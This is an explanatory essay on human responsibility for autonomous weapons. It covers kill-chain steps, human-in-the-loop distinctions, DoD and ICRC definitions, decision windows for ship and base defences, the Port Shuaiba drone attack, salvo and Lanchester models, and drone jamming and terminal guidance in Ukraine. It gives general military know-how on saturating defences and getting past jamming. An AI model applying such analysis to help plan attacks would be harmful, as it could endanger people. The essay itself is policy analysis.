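# Human responsibility in fast warfare with large numbers of autonomous systems

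## Speed, numbers and the ways a human can take part in an attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have long had such weapons. Ships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, and the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The desire for large numbers of autonomous weapons of many kinds is newer. On September 30, 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

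Speed and numbers both make it hard to hold people responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Some attacks end before a person has time to think about them, which is the usual problem with missiles and attacks on computer networks. Other attacks involve more machines than a person can follow, even if each machine is slow. In either case, a person may be at the controls and still have little influence on what happens.

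### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the process of finding and destroying a target the kill chain. Writers divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough here: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. For example, a drone unit might be looking for an enemy missile launcher behind the front.

In the find step, a sensor on the drone picks up a warm, truck-sized object under some trees. People have already shaped this step by choosing where to send the drone and what sort of object its software should look for. The next step is to identify the object, which might be the launcher, a decoy or a farmer's lorry. A person can compare the picture with other reports and ask whether civilians live nearby. Tracking, which means keeping the sensor on the object as it moves, is mostly technical work, but a person following the track may notice that the supposed launcher has just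 stopped at a school.

Then a person or a machine has to decide whether to attack. A person must judge whether the object is a lawful target, whether the military gain justifies the danger to civilians, and whether orders permit the attack. During the strike, a person may still be able to call it off for a few seconds, provided the radio link holds. Assessment follows, to establish what the weapon hit and whether the unit should attack again. In a series of attacks, this is the last chance to catch a mistake before the next drone repeats it. An engagement is the whole sequence against a single target, from selection to result.

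People and machines can share these steps in almost any combination. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones, humans controlled some of the attack. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, pick out and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact.

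### What happens if the person does nothing

People usually describe the human's part in an attack by its position relative to a "loop" of decision-making. The simplest way to tell the positions apart is to imagine that the operator falls asleep. With a human in the loop, no attack takes place, because the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead, because the machine attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it. With the human out of the loop, the attack goes ahead whether or not the operator is asleep, because nobody can stop it in time.

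The same drone can fly with a human in the loop or on it, depending on settings and orders. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is at the other end of the range. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can select and strike targets where jamming has cut all radio contact. If that account is right, nobody can then call the drone back.

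Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop also depends on how much time she has. Suppose a supervisor has a working stop button, a crowded screen and four seconds to act. She is formally on the loop, but if four seconds is too short to see that something is wrong, she is out of it, even though no rule has changed.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and its original 2012 version did not contain that phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the officials who revised the Pentagon's targeting doctrine in April 2026 wrote of future systems in which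 "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets the American rules, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore still be autonomous. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had been dropped, but the new text also defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little.

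In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, also defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force without human intervention after its activation. Sensor data triggers the strike when it fits a generalized "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

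The two definitions overlap so much that *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats them as one "standard view", but they leave out different things. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, but its definition fits cyber capabilities awkwardly because the sensors it lists measure things like heat, movement and weight. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides, falls outside the ICRC's definition however heavily that person relies on it.

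The Pentagon and ICRC definitions also differ, less visibly, on groups of targets. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Under the ICRC's wording, that weapon seems autonomous, because the operator chooses the formation but sensor readings determine which tank is hit. A defender of the Pentagon's category could reply that the target is the whole formation, which a person chose. That argument works for six tanks on a road but gets weaker as the group gets larger and looser. According to Just Security, there is no clear American rule on how tightly bound a group must be.

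Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view is too broad to be useful, since it puts landmines, radar-hunting missiles and the most sophisticated AI-guided drones under one name. That may be a fair complaint for weapons law, but the breadth helps with the question of responsibility, because neither the soldier who lays a mine nor the officer who releases a hundred drones picks the individual victim. The American text may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

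### Tempo, and forecasts of war without human decisions

The standard military reason for giving up human approval goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeating cycle. A force observes what is going on, orients itself (makes sense of what it sees, given what it already knows), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation and the cycle begins again. Tempo is how fast a force completes this cycle compared with its opponent. If one side completes it twice while the other completes it once, the slower side keeps acting on a situation that no longer exists.

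In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding will still need human judgment and experience. They also see pressure to reduce the human role in deciding, which a simple example helps explain. Suppose a cycle takes sixty seconds, ten of them for a person's decision, and automation cuts the other fifty seconds to five. The decision still takes ten seconds, but it now fills two thirds of the cycle instead of a sixth, and it is the only obvious place left for a commander to save time.

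In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), worried about people starting machines that act faster than they can and whose effects they cannot undo. Some of his work had grown out of wartime research on aiming guns automatically. In a passage that Schwarz quotes in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Wiener wrote that in such a case "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete". A stop button only partly addresses this worry, because the person must also find out in time that there is something to stop, and a warhead strike, unlike a mistaken bank payment, cannot be corrected afterwards.

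Later writers presented the warning as a forecast. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a software entrepreneur, wrote of "hyperwar", fighting in which machines react to one another almost instantly. Simonetti and Tripodi describe it as a future in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's cycle. According to the published summary of Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making.

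Both are predictions, and recorded practice looks more restrained. The ICRC found in 2025 that militaries generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and that a human operator supervised almost all of them in real time. It made an exception for mines, which armies have used with far less restraint. Hyperwar could still come, and the ICRC worries that swarms, offensive drones and wider lists of targets will weaken these limits. A supervisor's presence is also weak evidence of human control if there is too little time to intervene.

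### Less time for each decision, or more decisions

U.S. policy distinguishes speed from numbers, although the two often occur together and people tend to discuss them as one problem. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time to respond, while a saturation attack involves more weapons at once than the defence can handle.

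In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar picks up a single missile forty seconds before impact. Tracking it takes eight seconds, launching an interceptor takes two, and the interceptor needs fifteen to reach the missile. That leaves a decision window of fifteen seconds, the time in which a human choice can still make a difference.

If a hundred slow drones fly at 150 kilometres an hour towards a base that sees them thirty kilometres away, they arrive in twelve minutes. An officer would have minutes to think about a single drone, but one who spends ten seconds on each of the hundred can judge only seventy-two before they arrive, leaving twenty-eight that nobody has judged. This calculation ignores the time needed to shoot the drones down, which would leave the officer even less time to judge them.

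The two problems also need different remedies. A second officer would clear the queue of drones with more than three minutes to spare, but would not give the ship more than its fifteen seconds. A radar that gives ten seconds' more warning would extend the ship's time to twenty-five seconds, but at the base it would allow time for only one more decision. An attacker who sends many fast missiles creates both problems at once, so the defender has to solve both.

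### Three things "responsible" can mean

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and the swarm may search for them one by one. If we add to this example that one drone destroys a tractor and kills the farmer, who is responsible?

In one sense, the question of responsibility is about causes. The drone's software, the programmers who trained it, the commander who launched it and even the enemy's decision to scatter all helped cause the death. But calling something a cause doesn't mean blaming it, since even bad weather can be a cause.

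Responsibility can also mean the duty to prevent harm. Commanders have this duty before anything goes wrong, however careful they are. The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgment to a machine. The Pentagon also requires appropriate care from everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon.

It makes sense to ask who is liable or to blame only after the attack. Liability means that the law may punish someone or make them pay, and blameworthiness means that they acted wrongly. Either can exist without the other. A state may owe the farmer's family compensation even though no individual did anything wrong, and a commander may deserve blame for a reckless launch that happened to hurt nobody.

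The ICRC argues that people remain accountable because a human always makes the decision to launch. This is a good argument about who holds the duty, but it does not show that blaming the commander is fair if he could not have foreseen the tractor. The ICRC does not discuss the difficulties of holding users to account in that paper. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

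Responsibility is hard to judge because the person may have known very little at the moment of release. According to the ICRC (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", or exactly when or where. An artillery officer does not know who is standing where the shell will land either, but does pick the place and the moment. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon picks a type of target, an area and a period of time, and sensor readings determine the rest. What must a person know, and be able to do, to be responsible for an attack that he or she did not individually choose?

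## Automatic defences against missiles and drones

In 1980 the US Navy fitted the aircraft carrier Coral Sea with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. A sailor who switches Phalanx to automatic does not choose which missile it will shoot at, and usually doesn't know whether any missile is coming. Navies accept this because a person may not have time to do more than switch it on. That time can be estimated with simple arithmetic, and it varies greatly from one kind of attack to another.

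### Calculating the decision window

A radar can only detect what is above its horizon. Radar waves travel almost straight while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile that skims the sea stays hidden until it is quite close. The distance at which it can first appear, in kilometres, is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. (If the waves travelled perfectly straight, the constant would be 3.57, but the atmosphere bends them slightly downwards, so a radar reaches a little past the visible horizon.) The defence then needs some of the remaining time for itself:

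decision window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / missile speed − interceptor flight time − tracking and launch time

The minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which destroying a missile still protects the ship. It is greater than zero because wreckage can still hit the ship. In a 1983 exercise, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim hit a target drone at close range, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship and killed a civilian instructor.

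In this illustrative example, a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is 27.6 kilometres away. The crew wants to destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. Tracking and launch take 13 seconds, and the interceptor, flying at 1 kilometre per second, needs another 2 seconds to cover that distance. The table compares a missile flying just below the speed of sound, one flying at about three times that speed, and a slow drone flying higher up.

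| Illustrative threat | Detection range | Time until it is 2 km away | Decision window | Time for each if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, 5 m high | 27.6 km | 85 s | 70 s | 7 s |
| Missile at 1,000 m/s, 5 m high | 27.6 km | 26 s | 11 s | 1 s |
| Drone at 50 m/s, 100 m high | 59.6 km | 19 min | 19 min | almost 2 min |

An officer with seventy seconds to judge an approaching drone can check whether the object answers an electronic identification signal, ask whether an airliner is due, and perhaps call another ship. With eleven seconds to judge a fast missile, she can do little more than accept or reject what the screen shows. If she has to judge ten such missiles one after another in that time, she has roughly a second for each, barely enough to read a label.

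These figures are generous, because a small object may come much closer than the horizon before the radar can distinguish it from waves or birds. The calculation also allows for only one shot. If the crew wants time for a second, it may need three seconds to notice a miss and launch again, plus two for the new interceptor to reach the missile. A missile at 1,000 metres per second covers five kilometres in that time, so the first interception has to happen seven kilometres away. This cuts the window from eleven seconds to less than one. Against the slower missile, the window only drops from 70 seconds to 64.

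Doubling the interceptor's speed would give the officer only one more second. Cutting tracking and launch from thirteen seconds to five would leave her almost nineteen seconds against the fast missile, so automating routine steps can make time for a human decision as well as replace one. A radar on an aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile at about 235 kilometres, leaving her over three and a half minutes.

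### How four defences find a target and fire

Phalanx's search radar measures each object's position, speed and direction. A computer discards anything that is moving away, could not turn sharply enough to hit the ship, or is outside speed limits that the operator can adjust. These tests consider only movement, and Phalanx does not send the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, so it can misidentify an aircraft that moves like a missile.

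At about eight kilometres a narrower tracking radar takes over. At about two kilometres the gun either fires or recommends firing, depending on the mode the crew has set. It fires 75 rounds a second and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets, and a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about twenty seconds. In the recommending mode a human is in the loop, but when the recommendation comes, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is less than seven seconds from the ship, and one travelling at 1,000 is two seconds away. In automatic mode the human is on the loop only while she could still notice a mistake and stop the gun.

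The crew can also decide to keep Phalanx from firing by leaving it in standby. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was in the Persian Gulf, observing the war between Iran and Iraq, and its crew had the gun in standby because nobody expected an attack. The gun therefore did not fire when an Iraqi jet launched two missiles at the ship by mistake, killing 37 sailors. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile from Yemen that came within a mile of the ship.

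Phalanx is a last resort, while Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area and controls long-range missiles. Its radar can follow more than a hundred objects at once, and its computers compare their movements with identification signals, known air routes and reports from other ships. The crew writes rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, in advance, using features such as speed, height, heading, distance and identity. A rule might cover any object that sends no friendly signal and approaches low and fast from the direction of an enemy coast.

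The crew also chooses how much Aegis does without a person. In manual mode, people direct most of the engagement. Two intermediate modes leave more of the preparation to the computers, but someone still has to order the shot. In a mode called Auto-Special, Aegis launches at anything that fits the rules unless a person stops it. A separate switch blocks all firing. The officer who wrote the rules beforehand may therefore have the most influence over an automatic launch, and the sailor at the console very little. Because the rules are in writing, investigators can later read what the officer thought a threat would look like, which the position of a switch would not show them.

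Israel designed Iron Dome mainly against rockets, which are easier to predict than missiles that steer. Once a rocket's motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its path, so after a few seconds of tracking a computer can estimate where it will land. If that is an empty field, the battery does not fire, which saves an expensive interceptor. People therefore make an important decision when they choose which areas to mark as protected on the map. If nobody has updated the map since a new housing estate was built, Iron Dome could work as designed and still let a rocket hit the houses. Israel keeps the details of the firing modes secret, but as far as outsiders can tell, a crew can approve each launch or let the battery launch by itself under supervision. Residents of Sderot, a town next to Gaza, have about fifteen seconds to reach shelter when the alarm sounds, so an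 operator there has very little time to approve a launch.

Trophy, an Israeli system that protects a single tank, has the least time to react. Small radars cover every side of the vehicle. When a rocket or missile approaches, a computer works out whether it will hit, and if so a launcher turns and fires a burst of metal projectiles into its path. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from a hundred metres away at an average speed of 200 metres per second arrives in half a second. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light. The crew can arm Trophy or switch it off, for instance when their own infantry are walking beside the tank, but they cannot intervene between the shot and the interception. Trophy also shows the crew where the shot came from. The crew decides separately whether to fire back at the people there, and has some time to do so.

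### Why these defences have met little objection

Trophy is probably the least controversial of the four systems, even though the human is out of the loop once it is armed. This suggests that taking the human out of the loop is not enough to make a weapon objectionable.

One reason is that automatic defences target objects. A missile has nobody aboard, so a needless interception usually does no more than waste ammunition and frighten people. These defences also operate in a small area, for a short time, and with their crew present. The sailors on a ship under attack know roughly what is within two kilometres of them. They can switch the gun to automatic when the danger rises and back again when a helicopter is due to land, and they may be killed if they get it wrong. The practice the ICRC described and the Pentagon's exemption for local defence involve similar conditions.

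These conditions help with responsibility in different ways. Aiming at objects makes a mistake less terrible. The other conditions make a mistake easier to foresee, because the situation when the gun fires is still more or less the one the crew assessed when they switched it on. So the commander can fairly answer for the result without having chosen which missile to shoot at. This depends on the conditions, which don't always hold. It isn't enough that the weapon is defensive, because a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people too.

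Since 1999 the US Navy has had a version of the Phalanx gun with an infrared camera, which makes it effective against small boats. The people aboard may be civilians, such as fishermen. This version also lets an operator identify a target by eye, which is sensible now that the gun may be fired at people as well as objects.

Defending a whole area weakens the conditions much further. Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can hit targets far beyond what their crews can see, in airspace that crewed aircraft also use. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. A battery that protects a city may also stay on alert for months, while airlines change their routes and new crews take over settings they did not choose. Solid bullets that miss their targets can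 fall on the people below, so when the US Army took a land version of Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 to stop rockets and mortar shells, it used ammunition that destroys itself in the air.

Small drones only partly fit the old conditions. They have nobody aboard, but a drone near a military base may belong to an enemy, a smuggler, a television crew or a teenager. Shooting it down can drop wreckage on a road, and jamming its radio link can disrupt other people's equipment. The argument from speed is also much weaker here, because an officer who has nineteen minutes to deal with a single drone does not need a machine to decide for her. If automatic fire against slow drones is justified, the reason must be that there are many of them or that nobody noticed them until the last moment.

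### The new American counter-drone rules

In December 2025 Hegseth signed a policy on defending American bases against drones within the United States. It replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders on the ground wide discretion, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. (C-UAS means defence against unmanned aircraft.) Commanders could previously act against a drone only inside a base's fence line, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. They can now act further out and treat an unauthorized flight nearby as a surveillance threat before the drone crosses the perimeter.

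There was a good case for changing the old rules. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general visited ten sites where drones had intruded. Several did not have the legal status they needed to respond fully, and some leaders were unsure which sites did. Finding out whether she is allowed to act can use up the nineteen minutes that a slow target gives a commander. The article also says that commanders may now judge a threat by the "totality of circumstances".

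The same changes weaken the conditions that made ship defence easy to accept. Beyond the fence, a commander knows less about who is nearby, and more of the drones will belong to people with no hostile intent. The "totality of circumstances" standard leaves room for good judgment, but compliance is harder to check afterwards than with a rule about crossing a line. Commanders may hire contractors to operate the equipment, as Fletcher reports in *US base commanders to have more say in defeating drone intrusions* (2026), which puts another organisation between the person who gives the order and the person who carries it out. However, the policy requires each base to submit a defence plan within 60 days and to hold regular drills. The task force in charge has also bought two DroneHunter systems, which use artificial intelligence to chase drones and catch them in nets, keeping them from falling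 on people.

Hegseth followed this with a directive on September 28, 2026, to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment, which can take months. It requires officials to treat delays in approval as an operational risk, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). According to the department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The directive does not change the rules for using the equipment against drones, according to the announcement.

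The directive does not change how long operators have to decide, but it could affect what they know about their systems. Reusing a review makes sense for a jammer that never changes but is riskier for software that distinguishes drones from birds, because an update can change the errors it makes without any outward sign. The risk will depend largely on whether officials count such an update as a material change. The directive also instructs officials to grant interim approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk, so some crews will use systems before the long-term paperwork is complete.

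Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A corrected version of the directive, dated November 5, requires senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also requires completed legal reviews to go to the department's top lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). An official who worries about her career may conclude that approving a request is safer, even when she has good reasons to refuse. But a refusal can also lead to deaths, and officials have often been able to refuse without leaving a record of who did it and why.

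### Port Shuaiba and the drone that nobody detected

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, tested American defences on a larger scale than any exercise could. According to the US Army's own investigation, described in ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of one-way attack drones, and US and partner forces intercepted most of its strikes. "Most" could mean 55 per cent or 99 per cent, which would let through 450 or ten of every thousand drones. Even an exact rate would not show how many interceptions a person approved.

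The investigation was about one drone that got through and hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on March 1, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. The soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at seven that morning. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their protective gear and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about twenty minutes later, according to the Associated Press's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*. No radar had detected it and no alarm sounded. Soldiers told investigators that they heard a strange noise for about ten seconds before the explosion.

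It was a Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone, with a jet engine that made it faster than the propeller version American troops usually met. Late detection, rather than this speed, explains what happened. The port is about 104 kilometres from the Iranian border, and at an assumed 150 metres per second, a drone needs more than eleven minutes to fly that far in a straight line. If a radar had picked it up halfway, the illustrative ship's crew, with the same fifteen seconds for tracking, launch and interceptor flight, would have had over five minutes to decide what to do. If they had started only when they heard the noise, they would have had ten seconds for work that takes fifteen, with no time left to decide. Removing the human decision would not have saved anyone, because even Phalanx and Trophy, which react much faster than that crew, need a radar to detect something first.

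The reason the radars missed the drone is still not public. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen* reports that, according to investigators, the drone dived vertically, which made it hard to tell from which direction it had entered the airspace. The dive may explain why the radars missed it in the last few seconds better than why they missed it in the minutes before. Two years earlier, a drone had killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, and the military initially assessed that it had probably flown too low to be detected. The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reports that Tower 22 had electronic systems for disrupting drones but no weapon that could shoot one down. By the horizon formula, the illustrative ship could detect a drone flying at 100 metres from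 60 kilometres away, but one flying at 10 metres from only 31 kilometres. Hills can reduce the range much further.

The all-clear shows another way in which people depend on sensors. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba left their bunkers because the people watching for attacks believed that the danger had passed. If the radars have a gap, the screen can stay empty as an attack approaches, and even a careful person who trusts it will wrongly believe that the sky is clear. Some of the useful warning came from the soldiers themselves, who had seen small quadcopter drones hovering over the port the night before, apparently to observe how the soldiers reacted to alarms. Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that one officer passed this up the chain of command and knew of no action that followed.

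Accounts conflict on whether Port Shuaiba had a real defence against drones. The Army says that all its bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. The Associated Press found that the port's only American air defence was a Patriot system more than ten miles away that was poorly suited to shooting down Iranian drones. Both claims could be true if the layers covered Kuwait in general but not the port. Several soldiers said under oath that they had asked for a counter-drone system in the days before the attack and had not received one. One said the reply was that the site was "not a priority".

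The decisions that left people exposed were therefore made days before the drone arrived, when officers had time to think. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect the soldiers and recommended no discipline. An American official said the inquiry had looked for facts rather than wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Sending equipment elsewhere may have been reasonable, since commanders had other bases to protect and intelligence reports had rated the port an unlikely target, although some officers dispute that rating. The September directive might not have helped, because it covers permission to use equipment rather than shortages of it, and its stated purpose is to protect American airspace. But the signed refusal it requires would at least have recorded who turned the soldiers down and what that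 person knew about the port.

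## What large numbers of cheap machines do to a battle

The drone at Port Shuaiba got through because no radar detected it. Drones can also get through a defence that detects all of them, if enough arrive together.

### The salvo equation

In the 1980s Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wrote a simple equation for warships that fire missiles at each other. It deals with a single salvo, a group of missiles that arrive at about the same time:

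ships lost = (missiles that would hit − missiles stopped) / hits needed to sink one ship

Suppose three ships sail together. Each can stop eight missiles, so the group can stop 24, and each sinks after two hits. If an enemy fires 24 well-aimed missiles, no ships sink. If he fires 30, six get through and all three ships sink. A quarter more missiles makes this difference because the first 24 use up the defence.

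Those first 24 do not need to be good missiles. If twelve of the 30 are decoys that the crews cannot tell from real missiles, the ships still stop 24 objects and let six through. On average, 3.6 of those six carry warheads, enough to sink almost two ships. Saturation therefore favours cheap weapons. According to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the US Army wants $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors, or about $4.3 million each. Most outside estimates put the cost of a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so one interceptor costs as much as 85 to 215 drones.

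Price matters most in a long campaign, where a defender may run out of interceptors after weeks of small raids without ever facing too many drones at once. The salvo equation does not cover this. It also assumes that the defenders share out the targets perfectly and stop every drone until they reach their limit, but real defences let some through well before that. On the night of September 7, 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys, spread over many hours and much of the country. It said it stopped 747 of them, or 92 per cent, and recorded 56 drone strikes. At the same rate, about six of 80 drones would have got through, so a defence that keeps stopping the same percentage will still take more hits each month if the raids grow.

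### Lanchester's square law

People who argue for large numbers of weapons often cite an older model. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still shooting. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one member of each side destroys opponents, then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

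Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. Side A therefore wins if aA² is larger than bB². Numbers are squared, while effectiveness is not, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to divide its fire among. If 100 tanks fight 50 equally good ones to the end, about 87 of the 100 survive (the square root of 10,000 − 2,500). Each of the 50 would have to be four times as effective for an even fight.

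Lanchester's square law holds only if all shooters can see and reach every enemy, and if each turns to a new target as soon as the last one is destroyed. In a narrow pass, where only the front ranks can fight, the advantage of numbers is much smaller. In 1954, J. H. Engel fitted the square law closely to the battle of Iwo Jima, but researchers who later tried Lanchester's equations on Kursk and the Ardennes found poor fits.

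One-way attack drones break the assumptions in another way. A drone that explodes on its target cannot attack another, so 100 drones score at most 100 hits however long the battle lasts. Hughes's equation suits them better. Under it, doubling the number of drones is less likely to quadruple their value, and it matters more whether they arrive together.

### Too few pilots and too much jamming

The first reason large numbers encourage autonomy is a shortage of pilots, but it is easy to mistake where that shortage occurs. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme began in December 2025 with a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is roughly 466 drones a day, at less than $3,000 each. If a pilot can fly ten one-way drones in a day, 47 pilots could use up the whole supply.

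If a commander wants 500 of those drones over the target at the same moment and each needs a pilot, she needs 500 pilots and 500 clear video channels for a few minutes' work. Saturation requires the drones to arrive together, and flying so many at once, more than the size of the stockpile, makes a pilot for every drone impractical.

Jamming is a second reason. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or the drone's video. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times stronger than the commands. The link tends to fail close to the target, where the defenders keep their jammers and where a hill may also block the signal to a low-flying drone. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London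 defence institute, estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. The causes included jamming, poor flying and faulty parts.

Both armies also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unwind a hair-thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and commands, and radio jammers cannot affect it, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the fibre and its spool add weight, limit range and can snag, and every drone still needs its own pilot. Fibre therefore works well for a careful attack on a single vehicle but is little help to a commander who wants 500 drones in the air.

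### Letting the drone finish the attack

The most common compromise in Ukraine automates only the last part of the flight. A pilot flies the drone towards the front, finds a target in the video and marks it on the screen. A small onboard computer then compares each new picture with the last to find the marked patch, and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on. The Bumblebee, which companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine, works this way, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The vision computer in such drones can be a Raspberry Pi, a cheap board popular with hobbyists.

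At 25 metres per second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in twenty seconds. If the link is lost, nobody can call it back during that time, even if a child walks up to the truck, and the software may switch from the marked truck to a similar one beside it. But a person chose that truck and knew roughly when the drone would reach it. An artillery crew gives up control of a shell for about as long. The drone is probably semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, and it is much easier to say who chose its target than with the Russian V2U, which searches for targets by itself.

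The benefit of the guidance is uncertain. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures appear to come from the people who build and fly the drones rather than from a controlled trial. Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies that 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary drones reach their targets. If the starting rate is 40 per cent, a rise to 70–80 per cent would at most double it. Transformer reports that weapons like the Bumblebee are less accurate than skilled humans.

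Both reports could be right. Suppose a good pilot hits the target on 80 per cent of flights when her link works, but jamming breaks the link on three flights in four. She then hits on only 20 per cent of all flights. Software that hits on 60 per cent of flights, with or without a link, would hit three times as often. Where there is little jamming, the pilot should do better than the software.

Better guidance also reduces the number of drones an attack needs, because the salvo equation uses the number that would hit. If 15 per cent of drones would hit, an attacker needs 200 for 30 potential hits, but if 75 per cent would, 40 are enough. Better autonomy can therefore replace numbers, even though using large numbers of drones is a main reason for wanting autonomy.

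### Launches and interceptors in Ukraine

Almost every figure on drone launches comes from the Russian or Ukrainian military. Russia's defence ministry claimed in March 2025 that it had shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night. The figure excludes drones that got through, and the ministry has reasons to exaggerate. Small drones at the front far outnumber these long-range ones. The Straits Times reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, mostly one or a few at a time.

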